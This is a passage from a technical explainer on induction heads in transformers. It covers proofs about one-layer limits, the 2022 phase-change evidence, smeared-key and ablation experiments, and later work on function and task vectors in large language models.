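A single layer compares only the starting vectors, so its score for "sat" can't depend on the "cat" before it. It therefore can't form an induction head, though it might produce the right answer in some other way. Olsson and colleagues later showed that a single layer can form induction heads if it is modified to blend each key with the preceding one.

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, proved a limit that holds for any method. In their task the input is a sequence of n symbols. The correct output at each position is the symbol that followed the most recent earlier occurrence of the current symbol, or a special mark if there was none. Suppose a one-layer transformer with h heads, vectors of m numbers and p bits of precision gets this right for every input of length n over an alphabet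 of three symbols. Then

```
h · m · p = Ω(n)
```

which means that the product must grow at least in proportion to n. The assumptions are generous to the transformer. Queries, keys and values can be any functions of a position and the vector there, linear or not. Any function may turn the final vector into an answer, so adding an MLP after the attention layer would not help.

The proof turns the layer into a way of sending messages. Alice has k bits, Bob wants one of them, and Alice doesn't know which. If she may send only one message, it must contain at least k bits. Now they write a sequence together. Bob supplies the symbol before each of Alice's bits: a question mark before the bit he wants and a 0 before the others. A last question mark ends the sequence. If Alice's bits are 1, 0, 1 and Bob wants the second, the sequence is

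```
0 1 ? 0 0 1 ?
```

A correct layer outputs 0 at the final question mark, which is the bit Bob wants. Each head's output there is a weighted average over all symbols. Alice can compute the average over her own symbols and their total weight without knowing Bob's symbols, and Bob can then add his part. She sends m + 1 numbers per head, or roughly h·m·p bits in total. Her message must carry k bits, and n = 2k + 1, so h·m·p must grow with n.

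The proof fails for two layers because a previous-token head mixes Bob's symbols into the vectors at Alice's positions before the second layer computes its keys, so Alice can no longer prepare her share alone. Sanford and colleagues note that a two-layer transformer can solve the task with a constant number of heads, constant-length vectors, and precision that grows with log n, provided the alphabet has at most n symbols. The smallest one-layer solution is therefore exponentially larger.

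The theorem doesn't rule out one-layer transformers of ordinary size doing the task, though. The small models of Olsson and colleagues have 12 heads per layer and 768 numbers per vector, so h·m·p is about 147,000 at 16 bits per number. The proof requires at most about 4,100 for their context of 8,192 tokens. If one-layer models fail to form induction heads in practice, the reason is more likely the simple one about attention scores. A layer that packs the whole text into its averages and then decodes them is possible under the theorem, but nobody would expect training to produce one.

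One-layer models learn a cruder kind of copying instead. Their heads attend to earlier tokens that, based on training statistics, could plausibly come next. Elhage and colleagues found one case that comes close to induction. Their tokenizer often has a single token for a name with a space before it, such as " Ralph", but splits the name into "R" and "alph" when there is no space. Some heads attend from "R" back to " Ralph" and make "alph" more likely as the next token. This works only for pairs the model learned in training, whereas an induction head can handle two tokens that never occurred together in training.

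Longer chains of lookups need more depth. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024) defines a task in which the result of one lookup becomes the starting point for the next. For example, "baebcabebdea" ends in "a". The previous "a" is followed by "b", so one hop gives "b". The last "b" before that one is followed by "c", so two hops give "c". If a conjecture about parallel computing holds, the number of layers has to grow with the logarithm of the number of hops.

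### Defining induction heads by what they do

Researchers can identify the circuit directly from the weights only in small models without MLPs. For larger models, Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by its behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one (prefix matching) and raise the logit of the token it attends to (copying). Random tokens matter because, in ordinary text, a simple copying head could look like an induction head by attending to words that often come next.

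To measure prefix matching, they take 25 random tokens, leaving out the most and least common ones, repeat them four times and put a start token in front. For a token at position i, the earlier copies are 25, 50 and 75 places back, and the tokens that followed them are 24, 49 and 74 places back. The score adds up the attention on those tokens and averages over the 75 tokens in the second, third and fourth copies:

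```
prefix-matching score = average over i of ( A_(i,i−24) + A_(i,i−49) + A_(i,i−74) )
```

Terms that would refer to positions before the first copy are omitted. The paper's description is easy to misread because in places it refers to the tokens before the earlier copy, although it also says that the head attends to the token that induction would predict. It also speaks of averaging all the entries, but an average of single entries couldn't exceed 0.5, and the paper reports scores above 0.9.

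The copying score uses 25 non-repeating random tokens. It takes the head's direct effect on the logits, keeps only the increases above the mean, and measures how much of their total goes to the attended token. The result runs from −1 to 1. Both scores are averages over ten sequences, and neither has a fixed cutoff. Olsson and colleagues describe a continuum, with a clear group of heads far above chance.

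In small attention-only models, the two behavioural scores correlate well with the eigenvalue tests, so defining induction heads by behaviour or by mechanism identifies mostly the same heads. But a head that composes through queries, as in GPT-2, passes the behavioural test with a different circuit. The behavioural test also uses only exact repetition, so it can't show what else a head does.

Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reported a more direct test of the mechanism in a comment published with the paper by Olsson and colleagues. His group replaced the attention of heads in two-layer models with idealised versions, and measured how much of the performance lost by removing the head each version restored. For the previous-token head, attending only to the previous token restored 99%. For the induction head, attending only to exact matches, or to the first token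 when there were none, restored about 65%. Adding matches on two preceding tokens restored another 10%. The first rule captures most of what the induction head contributes, but about a quarter depends on attention that neither rule describes.

### Heads that match loosely

Olsson and colleagues looked for heads in a model with 40 layers and 13 billion parameters that pass the behavioural test but also do something more abstract. They describe three:

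| Head | Copying score | Prefix-matching score |
|---|---|---|
| Literal copying | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Translation | 0.20 | 0.85 |
| Pattern matching | 0.69 | 0.94 |

Given a sentence in English, then French, then German, the translation head attends from each word to the word in the earlier versions whose meaning comes next. Its attention jumps around where the word order differs. This resembles induction with a looser match. The head matches the current word A to a similar earlier word A*, then promotes something like the word that followed A*.

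The pattern-matching head works on lists such as "July bird: 0" and "purple pear: 3", where the label depends on whether the line combines a month or a colour with an animal or a fruit. From the colon, the head puts about 65% of its attention on the labels of lines in the same category. With four categories, attention spread evenly over the labels would put about 25% there. The head often skips lines that share a word with the current one but belong to a different category, so it isn't just matching words. (The paper places this head in layer 8 in one passage and layer 26 in another.)

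The pattern-matching head clearly fits the behavioural definition. The translation head is harder to classify because it matches strongly but has a low copying score (0.20). Even when it attends to the right word, it doesn't always directly raise the logit of the translation. Olsson and colleagues guess that later layers process its output. If so, the head finds the right place in the text, and later layers do much of the translating.

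We can't check either head against the mechanism, because the model is too large and contains MLPs. Olsson and colleagues suggest that the circuit may be the same but with more abstract inputs. If earlier layers give "temple" similar vectors in English and French, the head's matching matrix will match the two words without any change to the head. Their suggestion is plausible, but it rests on a few selected examples. A head that performs well on repeated random tokens may use a different method on a list of categories. The right label could also come from elsewhere in the model, such as a function-vector head, whose output summarizes the task.

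### Induction heads as estimators

So far each word had a single match. If "sat" followed "cat" twice and "ran" followed it once, an induction head with high scores puts about two thirds of its attention on "sat" and one third on "ran". Its output then reflects how often each word followed "cat" in the text. In the task of Sanford and colleagues, by contrast, only the most recent occurrence counts. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025), a guide to building transformers by hand, notes that the induction task has several variants with slightly different solutions.

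N-gram models, which were standard before neural networks, predict from such frequencies. A bigram model counts what followed the last word, a trigram model what followed the last two, and so on. Longer contexts are more informative but rarer. With five symbols there are 25 possible contexts of length two, so a sequence of 64 symbols contains each of them only two or three times on average. Plain counting also gives a probability of zero to anything that hasn't happened yet. Classical language models used smoothing to deal with this, for example by mixing counts from contexts of different lengths.

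D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026), in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, showed that an induction circuit can do the same. Their circuit has k previous-token-style heads in the first layer, which copy the tokens one, two and up to k places back. A single head in the second layer then counts how many of the last k tokens agree with the k tokens before each earlier position s. If every agreement adds β to the attention score, the circuit predicts token m with probability

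```
P(m) = Σ exp(β · matches(s)) over positions s that hold m
       / Σ exp(β · matches(s)) over all positions s
```

Suppose k is 2 and the text ends in "big cat". Earlier, "big cat sat" occurred once and "old cat ran" three times, while nine other positions held other words and had no matching context. The full match has a weight of exp(2β), each partial match has a weight of exp(β), and each of the other nine positions has a weight of 1.

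| Setting | "sat" | "ran" | Other words |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 2 | 64% | 26% | 10% |
| β = 5 | 98% | 2% | under 0.1% |
| β = 2, without "big cat sat" | 0% | 71% | 29% |

With a large β, the circuit counts only exact matches, the limit studied in earlier theory. With a moderate β, it also uses partial matches. If the full context has never occurred, the circuit relies on partial matches without needing a separate fallback rule. Jelinek–Mercer smoothing, the classical method of mixing context lengths, fixes the share of each length in advance, whereas the circuit's shares depend on the text. The circuit also counts matches with a gap, as when "big" agrees but "cat" does not.

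A start token adds a second kind of smoothing. It gets the same attention score whatever the text, and if its vector is spread evenly over the vocabulary, it has the same effect as adding a few extra occurrences of every token. If there are five possible tokens, each with one extra count, and only one of them has followed the context, once, that token gets a probability of (1 + 1) / (1 + 5), or one third, instead of 1.

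D'Angelo and colleagues then trained two-layer transformers on random sequences with five symbols, in which each symbol depended on the two before it. The trained models, including ordinary transformers with MLPs, reproduced the predicted attention patterns. When the rules for different contexts were unrelated, plain counting did badly on short sequences, while the trained models came close to the best possible predictor. In another set of sequences, contexts that shared their most recent symbol tended to have similar continuations. There, a hand-built circuit with only two trainable numbers did as well as the fully trained models, and training gave more weight to a match on the most recent symbol than on the older one.

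These results explain loose matching only when part of the context agrees exactly. They don't cover the translation head, which has to treat two different tokens as similar, or show that large language models use the same weighting on real text. But they make the circuit's limits less of a concern, because longer contexts don't require a deeper network. D'Angelo and colleagues use more heads for longer contexts, and *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) proves that two layers are enough for contexts of any length.

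### Choosing between several matches

In large models, induction may depend substantially on the heads that select which earlier match to use. Saanum, Demircan and colleagues tested this in *A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models* (2025), using three Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. They took eight random tokens, arranged them in four different orders, and repeated each order eight times in a shuffled sequence of 256 tokens. Since each token has different successors in different orders, attending equally to all its earlier successors doesn't help much in predicting the next token. In a harder version, the orders themselves formed longer repeating patterns.

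All three models learned to predict both kinds of sequence. Their earlier induction heads were static, spreading attention over all the successors of a token. Some later ones were adaptive and attended more to successors from the right order as the sequence went on. When Saanum and colleagues set the output of all induction heads to zero, the two smaller models fell to chance, while the largest got much worse but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of other heads, chosen at random, had little effect.

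Saanum and colleagues point out that this explains in-context learning by heads that themselves learn in context, so they looked for what guides the adaptive heads. They trained simple classifiers on each head's output to tell whether the current block of tokens had the same order as the previous one. The classifiers were over 90% accurate for several heads, which they call context-matching heads. One of these, head 4 in layer 13 of the 1.5-billion-parameter model, attends from each token to the one before, exactly as a previous-token head does. Another attends to a longer run of preceding tokens.

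When head 4 was ablated, an induction head in the next layer still attended mostly to successors, but almost stopped preferring those from the right order. This was surprising because, if head 4 only supplied the previous token, the induction head should have lost its ability to find successors. Other previous-token heads may have supplied that information, which would explain why it could still find them. Saanum and colleagues conclude that a chain of heads, each looking back one token, can carry information about a longer context forward.

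Removing all context-matching heads made both the models' predictions and the induction heads' attention much less accurate, while removing the same number of random heads had a much smaller effect. This is weaker evidence that the heads infer context, because at least one of them has a previous-token pattern, and damaging the basic circuit would also lower both measures. Removing the single head distinguishes between these two explanations, but Saanum and colleagues report that result for only one pair of heads.

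They also tried 16 ordinary English prompts, each in two versions. One prompt mentions San Antonio with the Alamo and San Francisco with the Golden Gate Bridge, and ends with "After seeing the Alamo I realized how much I liked San". An adaptive head attended more to "Antonio" than to "Francisco", while a static head attended to both about equally. Counting n-grams would not identify the right city, since "liked" came before neither name earlier in the prompt. An earlier part of the network must connect the Alamo with San Antonio, using the prompt or knowledge from training, before the induction head can attend to the right name.

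## The 2022 case that induction heads drive in-context learning

Induction heads can copy sequences, estimate frequencies and sometimes match words by meaning, but these abilities don't establish how much of a model's in-context learning comes from them. In March 2022, Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, proposed that induction heads, including those that match loosely, might be the mechanism for most in-context learning in large transformers. They described their evidence as "preliminary and indirect". They measured in-context learning by the token-loss difference, not few-shot accuracy.

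Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers, with one training run for each. The small models had one to six layers, some with MLPs and some without, and were trained on about 10 billion tokens. Six "full-scale" models ranged from 13 million parameters in 4 layers to 13 billion in 40 layers. They also ran more than 50,000 ablations of single heads, repeating them throughout training. Six attention-only models of one to six layers have 252 heads in total, so testing every head at 200 snapshots (saved copies of the model) takes 50,400 ablations.

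The case consists of six arguments. Olsson and colleagues graded each one as evidence that induction heads contribute some in-context learning, and as evidence that they contribute most of it. The table gives the grade for "some" first and the grade for "most" second, with a dash where they gave no grade.

| Argument | Small, attention only | Small, with MLPs | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads and in-context learning appear together | medium / medium | medium / medium | medium / medium |
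| Making the heads easier to form moves the improvement | medium / medium | medium / medium | weak / weak |
| Removing the heads reduces in-context learning | strong / strong | strong / medium | – / – |
| Some induction heads do abstract tasks | – / – | – / – | plausible / plausible |
| The mechanism should help with later tokens | strong / weak | strong / – | medium / – |
| Large models resemble small ones | – / – | – / – | analogy / analogy |

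The evidence that induction heads drive most in-context learning is graded strong only for small models without MLPs, where it comes from ablations. For large models, the evidence is graded medium at best, based on a correlation.

### An abrupt change early in training

In models with at least two layers, the token-loss difference stayed below 0.15 nats for roughly the first 2.5 billion training tokens, then rose to around 0.4 nats by about 5 billion and remained there. Olsson and colleagues call this the phase change, by analogy with melting ice. In the large models it came perhaps 1 or 2% of the way through training. The jump doesn't depend on the choice of tokens 50 and 500. Before the phase change, the loss largely stopped improving after about the 50th token of a passage, but afterward it kept falling past that point.

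Induction heads formed in the same window, when the prefix-matching scores of some heads rose abruptly. Training loss normally falls more and more slowly, but here it briefly fell faster, which made a small bump in the loss curve. The bump is notable because the loss averages over tokens from all kinds of text, so learning a skill such as arithmetic would hardly change it. One-layer models formed no induction heads, gained little from context, and had no bump.

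To compare how the models' predictions changed, Olsson and colleagues recorded each snapshot's loss on the same 10,000 tokens, each from a different passage. They treated these losses as the snapshot's coordinates in a 10,000-dimensional space, then used principal component analysis to find the two directions in which the snapshots varied most. When plotted along these directions, the paths of the models with more than one layer turned sharply during the phase change, while the one-layer model's path did not.

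During training, the models became much better at predicting the last token of "The Dursleys", a phrase that occurs several times in the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*. They became worse at predicting "Potter" in "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier occurrences of "Mrs". An induction head would cause both changes. The error is stronger evidence than the improvement, since a general gain in language ability would not make a model worse at "Mrs Potter". Olsson and colleagues offer the passage as an illustration, not as systematic evidence.

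They also checked whether the small models' training schedule could have caused the phase change. They reduced weight decay, which pushes weights toward zero, at about 5 billion tokens, too late to have started the change. Small models trained only on books went through the same phase change.

### How much the coincidence proves

Olsson and colleagues argue that two sharp changes are unlikely to coincide by chance in so many models, and that the simplest explanation is that induction heads produce the improvement. Over 75% of the final token-loss difference appeared in the window, but they call it naive to infer that induction heads account for that share.

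However, the 34 models are not independent tests, because models with the same dataset read the same examples in the same order. An unusual stretch of text might have set off both changes. The models trained on books make this unlikely, and so does later evidence. According to *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026), the training examples with the most influence on induction heads are spread evenly over training. The heads also continued to develop when the researchers masked 95% of the examples in the window.

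Shared settings may also explain why models of different sizes changed at about the same time. In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) found that they could use the number and length of passages in each update to predict when induction heads form. Model size made no significant difference. Many of their small models formed induction heads within the first billion tokens, so the window of 2.5 to 5 billion is not universal. The agreement in timing across sizes therefore adds little to the case, but the coincidence within each model still needs an explanation.

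That coincidence is hard to see clearly in the full-scale models because they have few snapshots. The small models have one every 50 million tokens, or about 50 in the window. Each full-scale model has only 14 or 15 in total, mostly at step counts that double each time. For models of up to 16 layers, three successive snapshots fall at about 2.1, 4.3 and 8.6 billion tokens, so only one lies inside the window. These snapshots are too sparse to show whether induction heads or in-context learning came first.

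A sharp change in the whole model can also occur without a sharp change in any one head. In controlled experiments that Barez and colleagues describe, many heads gradually developed induction-like behaviour, and their combined effect produced the abrupt transition.

The more serious problem is that induction heads and better in-context learning might have a common cause. Olsson and colleagues suggest that the phase change might occur when a model learns to combine heads from different layers through the residual stream. This would make induction heads possible, along with other mechanisms that improve predictions late in a text. One-layer models show no phase change, which fits both explanations because these models can't combine heads across layers. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) still described the match between induction heads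 and the phase change as an "interesting coincidence".

### Giving one layer the keys it needs

One can separate cause from coincidence by making induction heads easier to form and leaving everything else alone. An induction head needs keys that depend on the preceding token, and an ordinary transformer needs two layers to produce them. Olsson and colleagues built a "smeared-key" transformer that produces them in one layer, by mixing each key with the one before it:

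```
new k_j = σ(α) k_j + (1 − σ(α)) k_(j−1)
```

Each head learns its own α during training, and σ(α) lies between 0 and 1. The first token keeps its original key. If σ(α) is 1, the head is ordinary, and if it is 0, every later position has the key of the token before it.

In the earlier example, "cat sat mat cat", suppose there is a start token in front and a full match scores 5. With σ(α) = 1, the last "cat" attends almost entirely to the two "cat" positions, and "sat" gets 0.3% of the attention. With σ(α) = 0.1, nine tenths of the key at "sat" comes from the "cat" before it, so "sat" scores 4.5, while the two "cat" positions score 0.5 and the others 0. "Sat" then gets 94% of the attention, and this doesn't require an earlier layer.

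If induction heads are the main mechanism, a one-layer model with smeared keys should go through the phase change, and deeper models might go through it earlier than usual. If induction heads are only one of several major contributors, some of the improvement should come early and the rest at the usual time.

The one-layer model with smeared keys went through a phase change, while an ordinary one-layer model with the same training did not. The two-layer model with smeared keys went through it earlier than its ordinary counterpart. Barez and colleagues explain that ablating a head in a finished model shows only that the model needs the head at that point in training, whereas smeared keys affect whether and when the mechanism can form.

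The result also weakens the common-cause explanation for small models. A one-layer model can't combine heads from different layers, even with smeared keys, so learning to combine them can't explain its improvement. The modification also adds only one number per head, or 12 in the one-layer model.

But any head can use smeared keys, for example to recognise a two-word phrase, so some of the improvement could come from uses other than induction. The modified models that Olsson and colleagues present also have only one or two layers. They conclude that induction heads are the "minimal mechanism" for greatly increased in-context learning, but accept that larger models may have other mechanisms. The experiment also does not show whether the mechanism changes later in training. Because of these limits, they grade the argument as weak for large models.

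### Removing heads from small models

Olsson and colleagues removed attention heads at every training snapshot, and they consider these ablations by far their strongest evidence. In small attention-only models, almost all in-context learning seemed to come from induction heads, from the start of the phase change to the end of training.

Ablations are easiest to interpret in attention-only models. With the attention weights fixed, the logits are, apart from some rescaling, the sum of the heads' contributions and a term that depends only on the current token. More context can't improve that term, so all in-context learning must come from the heads. Removing a head subtracts exactly the terms that contain it. But fixing the weights understates the role of previous-token heads, which mainly determine where the induction head attends.

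Olsson and colleagues also tested whether removing a head undoes the phase change. They took the change in loss on each of 10,000 tokens from the start of the phase change to the end, and scaled the resulting vector to length 1. They then measured how far each ablation moved the losses along this vector. Suppose there were only two tokens, and the phase change lowered the loss on a repeated name by 0.6 and raised the loss on "Mrs Potter" by 0.8. The vector is (−0.6, 0.8), which already has length 1. If removing a head changes the losses by (0.3, −0.4), the result is

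```
(−0.6 × 0.3) + (0.8 × −0.4) = −0.5
```

so the removal undoes half of the phase change. In the real models, too, removing induction heads gave negative values.

In models with MLPs, the effects of removing heads no longer add up so simply. Removing a head can shift the inputs to an MLP and disrupt it, even if the head had no real role in in-context learning. Conversely, an MLP might use two heads but work reasonably well with either, so removing one would have little effect.

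Some of the small models also behaved in ways Olsson and colleagues could not explain. In the six-layer model with MLPs, removing one induction head had the opposite effect on the token-loss difference. The six-layer attention-only model developed an unusual head in the second half of training. It is not an induction head, but removing it had an effect similar to reversing the phase change. In the four-layer model with MLPs, the effects were much less concentrated in a few heads than in the other models. These exceptions don't overturn the overall pattern, but they make it harder to attribute all in-context learning to one type of head.

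Removing heads one at a time can also miss heads that do similar work. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) reports that the five heads that behave as induction heads in GPT-2 small account for 60.8% of its measured ability to copy patterns from the context. Disabling a wider group of thirty heads destroyed 94.7% of that ability, compared with a median of 1.9% for similar random groups, yet disabling the other heads in the group individually had almost no effect. Removing single heads can therefore understate the importance of other mechanisms as well as that of induction heads.

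Olsson and colleagues conclude that induction heads are the primary mechanism of in-context learning in small attention-only models. For small models with MLPs, they call the same evidence only suggestive.

### From small models to large ones

Olsson and colleagues did not run ablations on the full-scale models. A larger model has more heads to ablate, and each ablation takes more computation. They estimate that the total computation grows with the number of parameters to the power of 1.33, so a model 1,000 times as large needs about 10,000 times as much. Their arguments about large models are therefore indirect.

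One argument relies on heads that translate between languages or sort list items by category. These heads show that an induction head in a model with 13 billion parameters can do more than literal copying. Literal copying might even be a special case of what they do, much as "translating" English into English would be a special case of translation. But a few selected heads reveal little about in-context learning in general, and Olsson and colleagues claim only that they make the hypothesis plausible. The full-scale models with more than 16 layers also contain a few heads with high prefix-matching scores and negative copying scores, so in large models, finding an earlier match evidently doesn't always lead to copying what followed it.

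The mechanism is a better argument that induction heads contribute something. A method that copies from similar earlier cases usually improves as it gets more cases to search, so an induction head should help more at token 500 than at token 50. In two-layer attention-only models, the only other candidate that Olsson and colleagues see is simpler copying heads. One-layer models also have copying heads but gain little from context, so induction heads should be the main mechanism in the two-layer models. For large models, however, we can't work out from the mechanism alone what share of the improvement induction heads produce.

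Lastly, Olsson and colleagues extrapolate from small models to large ones. Both form induction heads, and both show the same rise in the token-loss difference and similar shifts in their predictions. If the mechanism changed with size, they would expect to see some sign of it, and they see none.

Part of the answer may be that the token-loss difference is a poor measure, since large models gain most of their advantage within the first ten tokens. The position of induction heads also changes with model size. In small attention-only models, they form in the last layer, so their output goes directly to the logits. In the 24- and 40-layer models, most form before the halfway point, leaving at least a dozen layers that can process their output further. An induction head in a large model could therefore be one step in a longer computation, even if it passes the same behavioural test.

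Large models also have more heads, which can combine in more ways. If all these combinations form during the phase change, then above some model size the ones that don't involve induction could together account for more of the improvement in in-context learning than induction heads do. Olsson and colleagues consider this the most compelling alternative to their hypothesis. The data on full-scale models can't rule it out, because the same improvement would appear during the phase change under either explanation.

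### Why "some" is easier to establish than "most"

A single clear case is enough to show that induction heads produce some in-context learning. If removing one makes a model worse at completing a repeated name but does no other damage, that head was contributing. Showing that induction heads produce most in-context learning requires a measure of the total and a way to divide it.

In attention-only models with fixed attention weights, the heads' contributions to the logits add up, so it is reasonable to divide the credit among them. Other models may have no single correct division. Suppose two heads are responsible for a token-loss difference of 0.4 nats, and either head is sufficient. Removing one changes nothing, so each seems to contribute zero. If both heads are necessary, removing either one eliminates the full 0.4-nat difference, and their apparent shares add up to 200%. Researchers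 would have to remove heads in groups as well as individually to distinguish these cases, and compare induction heads with other groups.

The evidence from training has the same gap. The token-loss difference would look the same whether induction heads produced the entire rise in in-context learning during the phase change or other heads that formed at the same time produced half of it. The smeared-key experiment could have revealed a second major contributor by splitting the rise into an early and a late part, but only in the two-layer model, since ordinary one-layer models have no phase change.

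Mechanisms other than induction heads can also use context. Olsson and colleagues discuss an experiment in which LSTMs, which have no such heads, did better than transformers on synthetic data designed to isolate a theoretical model of in-context learning. They suspect that the data lacked the structure that benefits transformers, and they expect transformers to do better on natural text. This reply is reasonable for a hypothesis about ordinary language, but it implies that the share of in-context learning due to induction heads depends on the text used to measure it.

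### What happens after the phase change

Olsson and colleagues acknowledge that their case is stronger for the phase change than for the end of training. The difference in loss between an early token and a later one can stay constant while the mechanism behind it changes. Suppose that, between the phase change and the end of training, the loss falls from 3.5 to 2.5 nats at token 50 and from 3.1 to 2.1 nats at token 500. The difference is 0.4 nats both times, but at the end of training it starts from a lower loss, so the model may need new mechanisms to produce it.

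In small attention-only models, the repeated ablations address much of this concern, since induction heads remained responsible for in-context learning until the end of training. But these models trained on only about 10 billion tokens, so the phase change ended halfway through training. In the large models, nearly all of training came after the phase change, and there are no ablations from any stage.

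Later work suggests that the heads can change considerably in that time. In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu (2026) followed three language models of about one billion active parameters through training. At each checkpoint, Xu selected the heads whose attention to the token that induction would predict was at least 50 times their average attention to other positions. Xu compared the heads selected when the first ones appeared with those selected at the end of training. Only about a third of the heads selected at either point were selected at both. In one model, OLMoE, the two strongest early heads had lost almost all of their bias toward the predicted token by the end. In another, OLMo, all the early heads were still selected at the end, along with new ones.

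Turnover of this kind is compatible with the hypothesis, because new induction heads can replace the old ones. It would be a bigger problem for the hypothesis if heads changed function. Yin and Steinhardt found that many function-vector heads, whose output summarizes the task, start as induction heads and change during training. So a head that helped produce the phase change could still contribute to in-context learning at the end of training, but no longer by induction.

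## Removing heads from trained models: induction heads and function-vector heads

Olsson and colleagues removed heads only from small models and measured the effect on token loss. Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, removed induction heads from two larger models and measured few-shot accuracy. The models were Llama-3-8B (8 billion parameters, 1,024 attention heads) and InternLM2-20B (20 billion parameters, 2,304 heads). They ranked the heads by prefix-matching score and disabled the top 1% or 3% (about 10 or 31 heads in Llama) by replacing each head's output with its average over ordinary English text. For comparison, they disabled the same number of random heads in the same layers.

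The first tasks use patterns that a model is unlikely to have learned in training. In one, the model must label "X H X H" as "Foo" because the letters repeat, and "Z E W F" as "Bar" because they don't. In another, "Foo" sequences are symmetric around the middle letter, as in "X B V B X". Word-pair tasks label a fruit followed by an animal "Foo" and a piece of furniture followed by a profession "Bar". If the query is "mango shark", the prompt never includes "mango monkey", so the model can't get the answer by matching the exact word. A harder version has four kinds of pairs and four labels.

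The table gives accuracy in percent with 10 examples in the prompt, or 20 for the four-label task. Guessing would score about 50 with two labels and 25 with four.

| Model and task | Full model | 1% induction | 1% random | 3% induction | 3% random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, repeated letters | 91.3 | 59.7 | 85.9 | 51.5 | 79.7 |
| Llama, mirrored letters | 80.4 | 53.0 | 74.6 | 50.7 | 71.5 |
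| Llama, word pairs, two labels | 99.4 | 96.2 | 99.3 | 69.4 | 98.3 |
| Llama, word pairs, four labels | 78.3 | 55.2 | 76.5 | 40.8 | 71.4 |
| InternLM2, repeated letters | 88.1 | 73.4 | 86.9 | 72.5 | 84.1 |
| InternLM2, word pairs, four labels | 77.3 | 67.9 | 76.8 | 41.3 | 73.1 |

On the repeated-letter task, ten examples raise Llama's accuracy from about 50% to 91.3%. Removing about ten induction heads lowers accuracy by 31.6 points, about three quarters of that gain, while removing the same number of random heads lowers it by 5.4 points. InternLM2's accuracy falls less on the same task, and removing three times as many heads lowers it only slightly further.

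Crosbie and Shutova also tested seven language tasks, such as judging sentiment or whether one sentence follows from another. They measured the benefit of examples as ten-shot accuracy minus zero-shot accuracy. Removing induction heads amounting to 1% of Llama's heads reduced this benefit by 63.8% on a task about subjective sentences, compared with 11.8% for random heads. On film reviews the benefit fell by 113%, so the model did worse with ten examples than with none. These percentages can exaggerate small changes. If examples add only four points, a loss of four and a half points counts as about 113%. Hate-speech detection was an exception, where removing induction heads from Llama reduced the benefit no more than removing random ones.

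For most tasks, removing the induction heads lowered ten-shot accuracy more than zero-shot accuracy, which suggests that these heads help the model use examples and aren't just generally useful. When Crosbie and Shutova replaced meaningful labels with "Foo" and "Bar", Llama could still do three of the language tasks. With these labels, removing 1% of heads lowered performance on each task by around 20%, and removing 3% lowered it no further.

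### Blocking only the induction pattern

A head with a high prefix-matching score might contribute through something other than prefix matching. Crosbie and Shutova therefore kept the heads but blocked part of their attention, a method called attention knockout. They masked attention in the same way as the causal mask, so that each token could not attend to tokens that had followed an earlier token of the same kind. For example, a colon could no longer attend to the labels that had followed earlier colons.

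Blocking 1% of Llama's heads in this way left accuracy on repeated letters at 65.3%, close to the 59.7% left by removing them. Blocking did more damage than removal in InternLM2, where accuracy was 61.2% after blocking 3% of heads and 72.5% after removing them. This may be because a blocked head's attention weights must still add up to one, so it moves information from the wrong tokens, while a removed head contributes a harmless average.

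The knockout shows that attention to these tokens matters on the abstract tasks, the only ones where Crosbie and Shutova tried it. But it can't show what the heads do with the labels they attend to. A head could copy a label, as an induction head does, or combine the labels into a description of the task.

### Vectors that carry a task

Two groups found evidence for such descriptions in 2023. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for heads whose output tells the rest of the model which task the examples demonstrate. Their method has three steps:

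1. Run the model on many prompts for one task, such as naming capitals, and average each head's output at the last token. Call the average ā.
2. Shuffle the answers in the examples, so that the prompt reads "Greece: Beijing, China: Athens, Egypt:". The model can no longer learn the right pairing from the prompt.
3. Run the model on the shuffled prompt, replace one head's output with ā, and record how much the probability of the correct answer rises.

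```
score = P(correct answer | shuffled prompt, head's output set to ā)
        − P(correct answer | shuffled prompt)
```

If the model gives "Cairo" a probability of 10% on the shuffled prompt and 25% after the replacement, the head scores 0.15. Todd and colleagues average this score over tasks and prompts. The highest-scoring heads are the function-vector heads, and the sum of their average outputs for a task is that task's function vector. Todd and colleagues used 10 of the 448 heads in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters.

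The vector can then replace the examples. Todd and colleagues added it to the residual stream at the last token of a new prompt, about a third of the way through the layers. They averaged accuracy over six tasks, including antonyms, capitals and English–French translation:

| Model | No examples | No examples, with vector | Shuffled examples | Shuffled examples, with vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
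| GPT-J | 5.5% | 57.5% | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| Llama 2, 70 billion parameters | 8.2% | 83.8% | 52.3% | 96.5% |

The percentages cover only queries that the model got right with ten proper examples, so they measure how much of its few-shot ability the vector restores. The vector also works in ordinary sentences. Given a phrase such as 'The word "x", means', GPT-J produced an antonym of x 1.5% of the time without the antonym vector and 55.2% of the time with it.

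Adding the vector in late layers has much less effect. If the vector promoted answers directly, the choice of layer should matter less, so Todd and colleagues conclude that it triggers computations in later layers. This would explain how a model answers "Cairo" when the word isn't in the prompt: the vector specifies the task of naming a country's capital, and later layers retrieve Egypt's capital from the weights.

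Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, used the whole residual-stream vector instead of the output of selected heads. They gave the model examples followed by a dummy query and saved the vector at the final arrow. They then inserted it at the same layer while the model processed a different query without examples, so the later layers had only the query and the saved vector. Across seven models and 18 tasks, this preserved about 80 to 90% of the accuracy of few-shot prompting. Without the vector, the models scored only 10 to 20%.

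In another test, the model saw examples of one task and received the vector for a different one. When the examples showed how to pick the last item of a list and the vector was for picking the first, the model gave the first item 78% of the time. The vector could evidently override examples that were still available to later layers. Hendel and colleagues tested only simple tasks with one-token answers, so a single vector may not be enough for tasks with several steps.

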